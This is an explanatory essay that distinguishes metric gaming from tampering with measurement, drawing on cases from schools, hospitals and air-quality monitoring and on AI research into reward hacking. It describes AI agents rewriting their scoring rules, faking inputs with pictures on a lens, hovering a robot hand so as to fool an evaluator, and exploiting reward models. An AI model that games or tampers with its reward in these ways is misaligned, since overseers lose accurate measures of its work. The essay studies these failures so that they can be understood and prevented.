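# Goodharting and reward tampering in institutions: how to tell metric gaming from interference with the measurement

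## Metrics, measurement and two ways a score can mislead

Hospitals, schools, police forces and software companies all report numbers that stand in for something harder to see. For example, a health ministry wants patients to get prompt and good care, so it looks at the share of patients whom an emergency department sees within a few hours. Prompt and good care is the *goal*, and the share is the *metric*, the number that stands for the goal. The hospital is the *measured party*. A measured party can be a person, an organisation or an AI agent, which is a program that acts on its own to complete tasks. The ministry is the *overseer*, the term for anyone who relies on a metric to judge, reward or sanction a measured party.

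A metric can rise without any progress toward the goal. Whoever is being measured may have changed their work to raise the score, or left their work unchanged and interfered with how the score is produced. Economists and social scientists have mostly discussed both as Goodhart's law, while AI researchers have a separate term, *reward tampering*, for interference with the measurement.

### From a pupil's answers to a school's score

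In an invented example, an education ministry wants a school's pupils to understand mathematics, and the metric is the share of them who pass a national examination at sixteen. The steps between a pupil's understanding and the school's published figure make up the *measurement process*, and something can go wrong at each step.

| Step | What happens in the examination | How someone could interfere |
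|---|---|---|
| Defining | The ministry decides which topics count as mathematics and which pupils count as the school's | Schools lobby to drop the hardest topic |
| Sampling | The exam board picks a few dozen questions out of thousands it could ask | Someone leaks the paper |
| Sensing | Pupils write answers in a supervised room | A supervisor points at wrong answers |
| Recording | Markers read the scripts and enter marks | Someone alters scripts or marks |
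| Classifying | The board turns marks into passes and fails | The board lowers the pass mark under pressure |
| Adding up | The ministry divides passes by entries | A clerk drops failed pupils from the count |
| Scoring | A formula turns the pass rate into a rating or a payment | Schools get the formula rewritten |

Suppose 200 pupils sit the examination and 120 pass, a rate of 60%, and the ministry promises money to any school that reaches 70%. Any of five changes would give the ministry a figure of about 70%. The school could teach better, so that 140 pass. It could spend the spring term on past papers, so that 140 pass but understand little more mathematics than before. It could keep 29 of the weakest pupils out of the hall, since 120 passes among 171 entrants make 70.2%. A member of staff could open the envelopes at night and correct 20 failing scripts. Or the board could give in to the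 schools and lower the pass mark until 20 more scripts pass.

Each method produces the same figure in a different way. With the past papers, the examination works as its designers intended, because the pupils wrote the answers themselves and the markers marked them correctly. With the corrected scripts, the teaching has not changed, and false information has gone into an unaltered formula. With the lower pass mark, the information is true but the rule has changed. Keeping weak pupils at home is harder to classify, because it changes who enters the sample, yet the rules may well leave that decision to the school.

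### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, where he and his colleagues had found a fairly stable relation in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If the relation held, the Bank could control the growth of money through interest rates, without limiting lending directly. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new system of monetary management, and Goodhart described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Banks free of the old limits competed for deposits by offering better rates, the broad measure of money rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of its discovery. In 1975 Goodhart drew the general lesson, half as a joke, that an observed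 statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

The banks changed how they did business because the rules had changed, and a statistic that had been informative stopped being so, though nobody cheated. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such regularities are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were gathered. He gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April predict weddings in June and, less closely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele considers the law close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that statistics from one policy regime cannot predict behaviour under another if the policy shapes the behaviour.

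Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997 about examination performance, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship. Her version is much broader than Goodhart's. It isn't limited to statistical regularities or central banks, and it doesn't specify how the measure goes bad.

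Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, had independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to distort the activity it should monitor. One of his examples was American police forces under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. Some corrupted the indicator by leaving citizens' complaints out of the books, or by not recording them until they had solved the crime. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of old unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, ones he had not committed, which corrupted justice as well as the statistics.

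Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first and Goodhart second in order of discovery. Some recent AI theory uses the two names to distinguish two regimes. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers, and a "Campbell regime", in which the agent is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself. A better evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime, but the paper conjectures that improving it may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, because the agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the overseer can repair it. The labels are handy but do not quite fit the history, because Campbell's own sentence covers distortion of the activity as much as corruption of the indicator.

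### Four ways for a metric and a goal to come apart

The best-known classification of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law is *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). It defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the most basic, and nobody can avoid it with an imperfect metric. If the metric equals the goal plus noise, then anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. When both parts follow independent normal distributions, and scores count from the average, the expected value of the goal G at a metric reading m is

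E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If luck on the day varies as much as understanding does, we should expect a pupil who scores 20 marks above average to be only 10 marks above average in understanding.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a range where the metric's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads low in winds beyond its design limit is a good guide to storm damage in moderate storms but not in severe ones.

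*Causal* Goodhart arises when the overseer's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A planner can use wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but enough windmills in one place will change the wind.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with their own goals. The usual example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

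Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the case of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. They call this "metric manipulation" and list it under causal Goodhart if the teacher is also the overseer. If the teacher answers to an overseer, the same act falls under adversarial Goodhart, as does cobra breeding. But the breeders handed in real dead cobras, which an official could count correctly, while the teacher's grades are false. The four variants were meant to sort failures by how the link between metric and goal breaks, not by whether the measurement was sound.

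*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies mathematically how the outcome of optimising a metric depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. The results depend a good deal on whether the gap has a heavy tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. The paper constructs a case with a well-behaved goal and a heavy-tailed gap in which pushing harder on the metric leads to over-optimisation. Tampering seems a natural source of large gaps, because drilling might earn a weak pupil a few marks, while someone who can write in the mark can choose any mark on the scale.

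### Where the term "reward tampering" comes from

Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI systems. A program computes a number, called the reward, from what happens as the agent acts, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The reward is a metric in the sense above, and the goal is what the designers intend.

Researchers worried early on that an agent might pursue its reward signal directly instead of doing the intended task. The older word for this is *wireheading*, which Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, trace to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner used electrodes to stimulate the pleasure centre in rats' brains. To analyse the problem more systematically, Everitt and Hutter mapped the path from the world to the reward. The state of the world leads to an observation,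 a reward function turns the observation into a reward, and the agent receives the reward as a signal. For each part of this path, they asked whether it could have been wrong or open to deception from the start, and whether the agent's own actions could modify it.

Metric gaming and interference with the measurement can look alike from outside. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent found that it could earn more points by circling and hitting the same targets than by winning the race. It exploited a faulty reward function without changing it. Everitt and Hutter contrast this real case with a hypothetical system administrator program that finds its own reward stored as a variable in the computer's memory and overwrites it. They draw the same distinction for observations. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime figures might black out its cameras, which modifies the sensors,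 while a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might point its fully working sensors only at the clean part of the room.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues (2018) gave the two kinds of failure their now-common names. They use *reward hacking* for any case where an agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. This includes *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and *reward tampering*, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They credit the idea of reward tampering to Everitt and Hutter, who used the word "corruption" in their 2018 headings.

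An experiment with Atari games, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, illustrates reward gaming. The experimenters trained a model to predict how good a stretch of play was, froze it, and trained a new agent to maximize the score the model gave it. As training went on, that score climbed while the agent's real game score plummeted. The agent had found play that the model overrated, without interfering with the model itself.

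They list four things an agent might tamper with: the human feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model uses, the code that implements it, and the place in the machine's memory that stores the reward. Their example is Super Mario World, where a flaw lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. In 2018 they thought such examples "somewhat contrived", but they already suspected that gaming and tampering would need different remedies: a more accurate reward model for gaming, and perhaps stronger protection of the software, hardware and feedback for tampering.

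### Broad and narrow Goodharting

None of this settled how people use the words. Everitt and Hutter themselves describe an agent that short-circuits its reward signal as "a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law". An agent that seizes its reward is maximising a proxy in place of the goal, and Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail when maximised. On that view, every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure, though plenty of Goodhart failures are not wireheading. For example, a school that drills its pupils for the test is still teaching them and has not seized control of the exam.

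Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term both broadly and narrowly within a few paragraphs. They introduce the law with students who cheat in exams, which raises their marks without improving their understanding. Copying from a neighbour or smuggling in notes corrupts the information the exam collects. Yet their technical definition makes Goodharting a kind of reward gaming, in which optimising the proxy at first improves the true objective but past some point harms it. They found this pattern in 19.3% of their experiments across a range of small simulated environments. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) still uses the term broadly, applying Goodhart's law to AI developers who train on public data containing a benchmark's own test items, report scores selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

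The broad sense is legitimate, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a number, but it does not distinguish a school that gamed its examination from one that rigged it. From here on, *Goodharting*, or metric gaming, has the narrow sense of raising the metric by changing the measured activity in ways that do not serve the goal, while the measurement process works as intended. *Reward tampering* means raising the score by changing the measurement process itself, whether an AI agent or a head teacher does it. It comes in two forms. *Input tampering* corrupts the information that reaches the scoring rule, as correcting the scripts did. *Scoring-rule tampering*, which AI papers call reward function tampering, changes the rule by which information becomes a score, as lowering the pass mark did.

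Some cases may not fall cleanly on one side of the line these definitions draw. Causal diagrams like Everitt and Hutter's can make the line exact on paper, but an AI that raised air pressure readings by pumping air into small domes around the world's barometers would leave every instrument intact. Schools offer hard cases too. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items in the final test. The pupils gave their own answers, so in one sense no record was false. But a few dozen items can represent a whole subject only while the teachers do not know which items they are, and the contractors had spoiled that sample by teaching to it. They replied that the agreed goal was defined as a better score on that one test, in which case the metric and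 the goal were the same and nothing had gone wrong. Most people still found the affair scandalous. When Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether it would have been acceptable to coach the pupils on similar items from other tests.

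## What was changed: the activity or its measurement

Everitt and Hutter (2019) draw the most exact distinction between gaming and tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they later revised with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. They built a causal model in which one can follow an action step by step to the reward. Earlier, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for AI agents, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had used "reward gaming" for both failures, applying it to agents that "introduce or exploit errors" in the reward function.

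### From the state of the world to the score

The model puts symbols to the path from the world to the reward: S for the state of the world, O for the observation and R for the scoring rule. It also gives both steps settings that could have been different, θᴼ (theta-O) for the observation step and θᴿ (theta-R) for the scoring rule:

O = O(S; θᴼ)

reward = R(O; θᴿ)

In a hospital, S would be what happens to the patients, and O would be the records of it. θᴼ would cover the clocks, forms and habits that link the two, and θᴿ would be the rule that turns a month of records into a percentage.

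An agent can raise its reward by changing S and letting the measurement process register the change. Input tampering changes θᴼ instead, and scoring-rule tampering changes θᴿ. The 2019 version of the paper adds that an agent that keeps learning its scoring rule from people might manipulate them into giving feedback that raises its reward.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's plain-language companion to the paper, describes the path through S as the intended way for the agent to get its reward. Gaming takes the same path. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a lift controller whose reward rises as total waiting time falls. It picks people up but never drops them off. If the designer adds travel time to the formula, the controller serves the lower floors well, but at busy times the upper floors don't add enough reward to justify the trip. In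 both cases, the controller leaves the sensors and the formula unchanged, and the recorded waiting time is correct. The causal model therefore separates tampering from other ways of raising the score. To separate gaming from real improvement, someone still has to judge whether the change in S served the goal.

An arrow in a causal model is a claim about what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain this in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. Season affects how long the sprinkler runs, so the days on which it happened to run for ten minutes also differ from other days in season. Setting it to ten minutes by hand removes the season's influence on the running time and lets the farmer find out what the sprinkler itself does to the pavement. Everitt and Hutter similarly define the relation between the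 world and the observation, a little loosely by their own admission, as the effect that intervening on some relevant feature of the world would have on what the scoring rule receives. In a hospital, one could ask a ward clerk whether the record would show a time an hour later if the patient had left an hour later.

Everitt and Hutter draw the model as a *causal influence diagram*, with squares for the agent's decisions, circles for events and diamonds for whatever the agent maximises. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only by influencing what lies upstream of its reward. It therefore has an incentive to tamper wherever part of the measurement process lies on a path from a decision to the reward. An overseer could draw such a diagram for a hospital before anyone had done anything wrong. If the hospital's own staff type in the departure times, an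 arrow runs from the hospital's decisions to the records. But an incentive to tamper isn't evidence that anyone did. Everitt and Hutter concentrate on incentives because these indicate how agents would behave as they become more capable, and they add that real behaviour also depends on training and chance.

The settings can also change without tampering. Whether a change counts as tampering depends on who or what started it and whom it benefits. A power cut that stops the hospital's clock is an accident. If the ministry, as overseer, raises its own limit from four hours to six, perhaps unwisely, Everitt and Hutter would call this user correction.

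### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds about, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so at each time step the agent receives

reward = θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

where θ(diamond) starts at +1 and θ(rock) at −1. Together these two numbers are θᴿ.

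In the version with scoring-rule tampering, each number in the scoring rule has its own square on the board and flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on that square. Suppose the board has one diamond and three rocks. An agent that delivers only the diamond earns 1 at each time step. An agent that steps on the square for rocks and then pushes everything into the goal area earns 1 + 3 = 4, though the original rule would score the same objects as 1 − 3 = −2. The scoring rule still receives an accurate count of what is in the goal area.

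Everitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment using a mechanic from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which words on the board state some of the rules and the player can push them around. The task was to collect diamonds, but the board had more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward, and then collected rocks. A second agent, which chose each action by the rule in force at that moment, left the word alone. The standard agent earned more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

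In the version with input tampering, the agent changes the input to the reward formula and leaves the formula as it is. The agent sees only the four squares above it and to its right, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Two special squares stand for θᴼ. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond to the view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent wherever it walks, so Everitt and Hutter compare them to small pictures taped to part of its camera lens. Four fakes fill the view, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The plan with the highest reward is to collect four fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area, where the formula counts four diamonds even if there are none.

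In such experiments, someone can always look at the board and count the real diamonds. Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers wanted. A health ministry has no such score. It sets a target for waiting times because it can't directly measure whether care is prompt and good.

A scoring rule is also easier to examine than the observation step that precedes it. As Everitt and Hutter point out, the rule is typically a program, and anyone with access can feed it an observation and see what reward comes out. The observation step takes the world as its input, which nobody can swap for a different one. A ministry could rerun last year's formula on this year's records in an afternoon, but it could not rerun a night in the emergency department with different clerks.

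Unlike rewriting the rule, faking the input can leave the agent without information it needs. In the gridworld, the agent and the scoring rule share the same observations, so an agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds can no longer see where the real ones are. Everitt and Hutter note that this restrains the agent somewhat, but not if the agent and the rule have separate observations. Something similar probably holds in hospitals. False departure times will cause nurses trouble the same evening if they use the official times to find a free cubicle, but not if the hospital compiles a separate return for the ministry.

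### Four ways to report 95 per cent

Suppose the ministry sets a hospital a target: 95 per cent of emergency patients should go home, move to a ward or transfer to another hospital within four hours. Last month the hospital met the limit for 900 of its 1,000 emergency patients, or 90 per cent. The managers can think of four ways to close the gap, apart from treating people faster.

They could admit 50 patients who do not need a bed to wards just before the four hours are up, which brings the figure to 950 of 1,000. They could leave the care as it is and type in earlier departure times for 50 patients who left late, which also makes 950. They could persuade the ministry's statisticians to exempt everyone who waited for a psychiatric assessment, which removes 53 late patients from the count and leaves 900 of 947, or 95.04 per cent. Or they could keep 50 patients waiting outside in ambulances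 until the department can deal with them quickly. The clock starts when a patient comes through the door, so those 50 meet the limit and the figure is again 950 of 1,000.

The equations suggest classifying these by restoring the intended version of one part at a time, keeping everything else as the hospital left it, and recomputing the score. If correcting the records lowers the score, the gain came through θᴼ. If restoring the original rule lowers it, the gain came through θᴿ. If neither does, the gain came through S.

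| Method | Reported score | Score with true records | Score under the original rule | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless admissions | 95% | 95% | 95% | S (gaming) |
| Early departure times | 95% | 90% | 95% | θᴼ (input tampering) |
| Exclusions | 95% | 95% | 90% | θᴿ (scoring-rule tampering) |
| Waiting ambulances | 95% | 90% or 95% | 95% | Depends on when a wait begins |

The needless admissions are gaming because those patients did leave the department within four hours, so accurate records and an unaltered formula give 95 per cent. The harm is on the wards, where people who are not ill enough to need a bed are occupying one.

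Recording a departure time earlier than the real one is input tampering, because the recorded time no longer depends on when the patient left. If the patient had left an hour later, the record would show the same invented time.

Whether an exclusion is tampering, and of what kind, depends on what was changed, by whom and why. In the example, the hospital got the rule changed and the records remained true. If the rule had always exempted psychiatric patients and a clerk had marked 53 people with broken wrists as psychiatric patients, that would be input tampering, because the records would be false. The published figure would be 95.04 per cent in both cases. If the ministry had exempted psychiatric patients of its own accord, because it thought four hours too short for a proper assessment, that would be a correction, not tampering.

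A hospital can also combine the two methods. With 25 needless admissions and 25 false departure times, it would again report 95 per cent. Correcting the times would lower the score to 92.5 per cent, so each method produced half of the gain. The criterion therefore applies to each contribution to a score separately, and one hospital can receive both verdicts.

We would need evidence to know whether real emergency departments do such things and how far an outsider could check the records. But the waiting ambulances are hard to classify even in the example, where we know everything that happened.

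An ambulance carrying one of the 50 patients stops outside at 10.00. She enters the department at 10.45 and leaves at 14.30. The record shows three hours and 45 minutes, and each time in it is correct, but she has been at the hospital for four and a half hours.

One could say that the hospital changed S, because it moved the waiting from a corridor to a car park, which changes how it treats patients, and the clock still worked as intended. On this view, holding patients in ambulances belongs with the needless admissions. One could also say that the patient's wait is the same as it would have been indoors and that only the link between the wait and the record has changed, so that the record now leaves out 45 minutes. On this view, the ambulances belong with the false departure times. The physical facts are the same on both views, and the only difference is whether a wait begins at the kerb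 or at the door. The ministry never specified which, and the managers, who have found this out, can choose the view that suits them.

Everitt and Hutter raise a similar problem when they list their model's assumptions. They assume that time passes in discrete, objective steps, and they warn that an agent could get more reward by manipulating how those steps are interpreted. They had computers in mind, but a hospital that decides when its own clock starts is in much the same position.

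### Who decides what counts as the instrument

Everitt and Hutter concede that nobody can identify tampering from a standard decision model. The usual model in reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. *REALab* (2020), a paper by Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, points out that this setup assumes secure access to feedback, which may be unrealistic when an agent is part of the same world as its supervisors and reward program.

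If the reward program is treated as just another part of the state, an action that flips θ(rock) is like an action that pushes a rock. To model tampering, Everitt and Hutter therefore split the state into the reward parameters and the rest of the board, which they call the proper state. They chose this split because they know what the board is for, and whether a move counts as tampering depends on that purpose. In Baba Is You, players are supposed to change the rules by pushing words about. Everitt and colleagues borrowed this mechanic for a task where the goal is diamonds, so the same push counts as tampering there.

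More data would not remove the need for this decision. An overseer cannot learn where a wait begins from ten years of hospital percentages. Kaddour and colleagues show that one can reverse arrows in the sprinkler diagram, so that slippery pavements appear to cause rain, and the new diagram fits the same statistics equally well. We reject it because we know how rain works. They also note that the assumptions behind causal models often cannot be tested with the available data.

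Identifying the instrument is not enough to identify tampering, because instruments vary in ordinary use. If a robot carries its own camera, the picture changes whenever the robot turns its head, which nobody would call tampering. Everitt and Hutter therefore count a change in θᴼ as input tampering only if it goes beyond the intended range of variation. In a gridworld, the designer can state that range exactly, for instance by ruling out all fake diamonds. In a hospital, nurses on a busy night type in departures from memory. If they all round down to the nearest quarter of an hour, a patient who arrived at 10.00 and left at 14.10 appears to have left at 14.00, just inside the limit. Whether that is tampering or a tolerable habit depends on how much rounding the ministry meant to allow.

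### A picture in front of the camera

One of Everitt and Hutter's examples of input tampering is an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera so that the scoring rule registers the task as finished. They recognize a difficulty with this example, which is that the camera is still doing its job of showing whatever is in front of it. If we describe the world completely, including the picture, the relation between the world and the camera's image is unchanged.

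Their answer is to consider only how the observation relates to the *task-relevant features*, such as where the diamonds are. The picture does break that relation, since the image would now stay the same if someone took the diamonds away. This seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on which features somebody has selected as relevant, and they can select too many or too few.

If we take the relevant feature to be the time that a clerk types, even plain forgery is not tampering, because the database still stores whatever the clerk types when the departure time is false. At the other extreme, if we take the relevant feature to be the goal itself, prompt and good care, the hospital's gaming becomes input tampering. An admission within four hours used to indicate that a doctor had found the patient ill enough for a bed. After the needless admissions it no longer does, so the relation between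 care and record has changed. Under this definition, nearly every case of Goodhart's law would become input tampering.

The distinction therefore works only if we describe the activity at a level between these two. For the hospital, the times when patients arrive and leave are a sensible choice. They are facts about patients, so a clerk cannot alter them at a keyboard, and they leave open whether the care was good. But this level is still a choice, and it is too coarse for the waiting ambulances, because "arrive" could mean reaching either the kerb or the door.

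Everitt and Hutter concede more when they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". A rule that rewards the sight of diamonds, real or fake, is badly specified. An agent that tapes fake diamonds to its lens exploits that mistake, and gaming was defined as exploiting such mistakes. In another of their hypothetical cases, which also fits both categories, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite navigation receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. They list this as input tampering, although the car found an existing bug rather than creating one.

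The overlap is only partial, because plenty of gaming involves no input tampering. The lift that ignores the upper floors, for example, games its formula without faking anything. Everitt and Hutter also have a practical reason to name input tampering separately, since one of their proposed remedies works against faked inputs but not against other badly specified rules. The narrow definition of Goodharting removes the overlap, but it then depends heavily on the requirement that the measurement work "as intended", and the gridworlds come with that intention already specified.

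*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, including Everitt and Kumar, 2020) classifies a very similar case differently. A simulated robot hand, learning to grasp an object from a human evaluator's feedback, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked to the evaluator as if it were grasping it. I see no difference in kind between putting a hand in front of a lens and putting a picture there.

 

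Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless attribute the hovering hand to inaccurate human feedback. They discuss tampering separately, as one of three challenges within specification gaming. The other two are capturing the task in a reward function and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the world. A comment on the copy of *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong classes capturing the task as part of a specification's design, and mistaken assumptions and tampering as part of its implementation. The waiting ambulances can also be seen as a case of a mistaken assumption. The ministry assumed that patients enter a hospital as soon as they arrive, which was true until the target gave someone a reason to keep them outside.

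### What institutions leave unwritten

Krakovna and colleagues say that such assumptions are more likely to be details that never occurred to the designer than conscious decisions, and that the risk grows as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail. Even a careful designer might struggle with their example of a system that directs traffic. It could satisfy its users by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn a high reward, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between serving the users' preferences and influencing them.

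Institutions seldom write down everything needed to apply the causal criterion. A target usually comes with a number and a deadline, but the criterion also depends on which events start and stop the clock, which patients count, how much delay or rounding in the records is acceptable, and who may change any of this. Where the documents omit these details, two honest people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a hospital tampered. An overseer who fills the gap after the scandal is choosing the intended conditions rather than discovering them, already knowing which hospital the choice will condemn.

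The criterion can be useful even when the specification is incomplete. No sensible definition of departure time would make the invented times correct, so inventing them was tampering, whatever the ministry left unspecified. Needless admissions are gaming under any definition that stops the clock when a patient leaves the department. A reasonable test for an accusation of tampering is whether it holds under every plausible reading of the rules. The accusation about the waiting ambulances fails this test, so the ministry would do better to say that the figure was misleading, which is true on both readings, than to accuse the hospital of interfering with the clock.

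The ministry could also add a rule that the wait begins when the ambulance stops at the hospital. Staff who still started the clock at the door would then be entering a false time, which is as clear a case of tampering as the forged departures. Ambulance crews might respond by waiting around the corner, and the ministry would have to add another rule to cover that.

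## How much was changed: treating only the place or day that is measured

To apply the causal criterion, someone has to decide where the instrument begins. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tried to avoid a fixed boundary by asking how much of the world the agent had changed. He uses the older word "wireheading" for roughly the same thing as tampering.

### Domes around the barometers

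In Armstrong's thought experiment, an AI controls the weather and earns a reward for raising air pressure. It could overwrite its reward counter, threaten the people who decide what goes into it, or take over the world's barometers and set them to read high. Armstrong considers all of these clear cases of wireheading, along with a subtler plan in which the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. Each barometer still correctly measures the pressure around it, but the pressure outside the domes hasn't changed.

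Suppose the domes grow and merge until a single dome covers the planet, and the AI pumps air into it. Pressure has now risen everywhere, which was the task, and Armstrong would no longer call it wireheading. Only the size of the domes changed, so tampering has gradually become doing the task, and at some sizes neither description clearly fits.

An AI that raised the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be acting on a large scale, but it would still badly fail the people who wanted better weather. Armstrong counts this as a failure but not as wireheading, because the AI would have changed the atmosphere itself, not just the measurement.

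Armstrong defines wireheading as an agent manipulating a *narrow measurement channel* instead of moving towards the goal. The channel is meant to measure the goal, is much smaller than what it measures, and stops measuring the goal once the agent has manipulated it. Unlike a causal diagram, his definition doesn't specify the channel in advance. We look at what the agent manipulated and ask whether "narrow measurement channel" is a useful description of it. The air inside a small dome around a barometer qualifies, even though no designer would have listed it as part of the barometer.

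Governments do build something like medium-sized domes, as the air-quality cases below show. A reader of Armstrong's post argued that the growing domes pose no real puzzle, because an AI with any reasonably simple objective would build either tiny domes or one enormous one. That may be true if the AI has unlimited air pumps, but governments have budgets and several aims at once.

Armstrong does not regard teaching to the test as wireheading, except in extreme cases, because drilling pupils is something a teacher would do anyway. He thinks the agent that circled to hit the same targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners probably wasn't wireheading either, because the game offers little else to do. The same trick would look much more like wireheading in SimCity, where the score should reflect a whole city's taxes, population and amenities, because the behaviour would be narrow compared with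 that goal.

The label also depends on what we wanted, as Armstrong had argued earlier that year in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019). Suppose a tester presses a button if an AI seems to behave well, and the AI's reward depends only on the button. If the AI tricks her into pressing it, that looks like wireheading. But if she is a meddlesome government inspector, and the laboratory wants her to press the button so that she will go away, the AI has done what the laboratory wanted, with the same software and the same trick. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a goal and is not a natural category.

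### Stations that miss the dirty air

Air-quality monitoring is the closest real counterpart to the barometers. The goal is clean air for people to breathe, and the metric comes from stations that each sample the air at one point. A low figure can mislead because the sampler measures the air at its inlet incorrectly. It can also mislead when the measurement is accurate, if the air at the inlet is cleaner than the air elsewhere or on other days. The cases below run from those in which nobody's air got cleaner to those in which a whole city's did.

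In February and March 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air samplers. Li Sen, who headed monitoring in Chang'an district, did it 12 times in a month, and three subordinates did it another 12 times on his instructions, according to trial documents cited in Caixin Global's *Court papers reveal how officials faked Xi’an air pollution readings* (2018). Li admitted he was following an order from the district's environment director "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". In Yanliang district, the head of environmental protection gave a subordinate a similar order and did not object when he learned of the cotton. He got 17 months in prison and the subordinate got 19, according to Caixin Global's *Seven imprisoned for stuffing cotton into air pollution monitors to skew readings* (2017). The court jailed seven people in all, and NDTV reported the offence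 as "damaging the computer information system".

The cotton made the readings false even for the air right at the inlet, and it did not clean anyone's air. This was tampering by both the causal criterion and Armstrong's. The officials seem to have wanted a believable figure more than a low one. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), they sometimes removed the obstruction when readings fell too far and put it back once pollution rose.

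A station can also mislead when all its readings are correct, if it is off while the air is bad. In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge for five days as political revenge. During the resulting traffic jams, a Jersey City firehouse's rooftop monitor for PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, was not recording. It was out of action for 13 days, the longest gap in the decade since its installation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed a malfunction. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, which fits an ordinary breakdown but doesn't rule out a planned outage.

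*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined how often the same monitor produced readings when local officials issued an air-quality alert, which shows that they expected bad air. It did not try to settle what happened that week. On average the monitor produced readings on 88 per cent of scheduled days. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that rate dropped by 28 percentage points on the day of the alert.

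They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Each monitor had few alerts, and a drop could easily be due to chance, so they compared each monitor's drop with the drops around randomly chosen dates and corrected for testing so many monitors at once. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was 64 per cent more likely to be suspicious in a county that violated federal air standards than in other counties of the same state.

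State and local agencies run these monitors themselves, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25 per cent of its scheduled readings every quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming they were like the rest. If a county had 68 ordinary days at 12 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre and 22 bad days at 30, its true average would be 16.4. If the monitor were off on all the bad days, the recorded average would be 12, below the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study. Using a model based partly on satellite data, Mu and colleagues estimated that the air at the suspicious monitors exceeded 15 micrograms on 23 per cent of the missing days.

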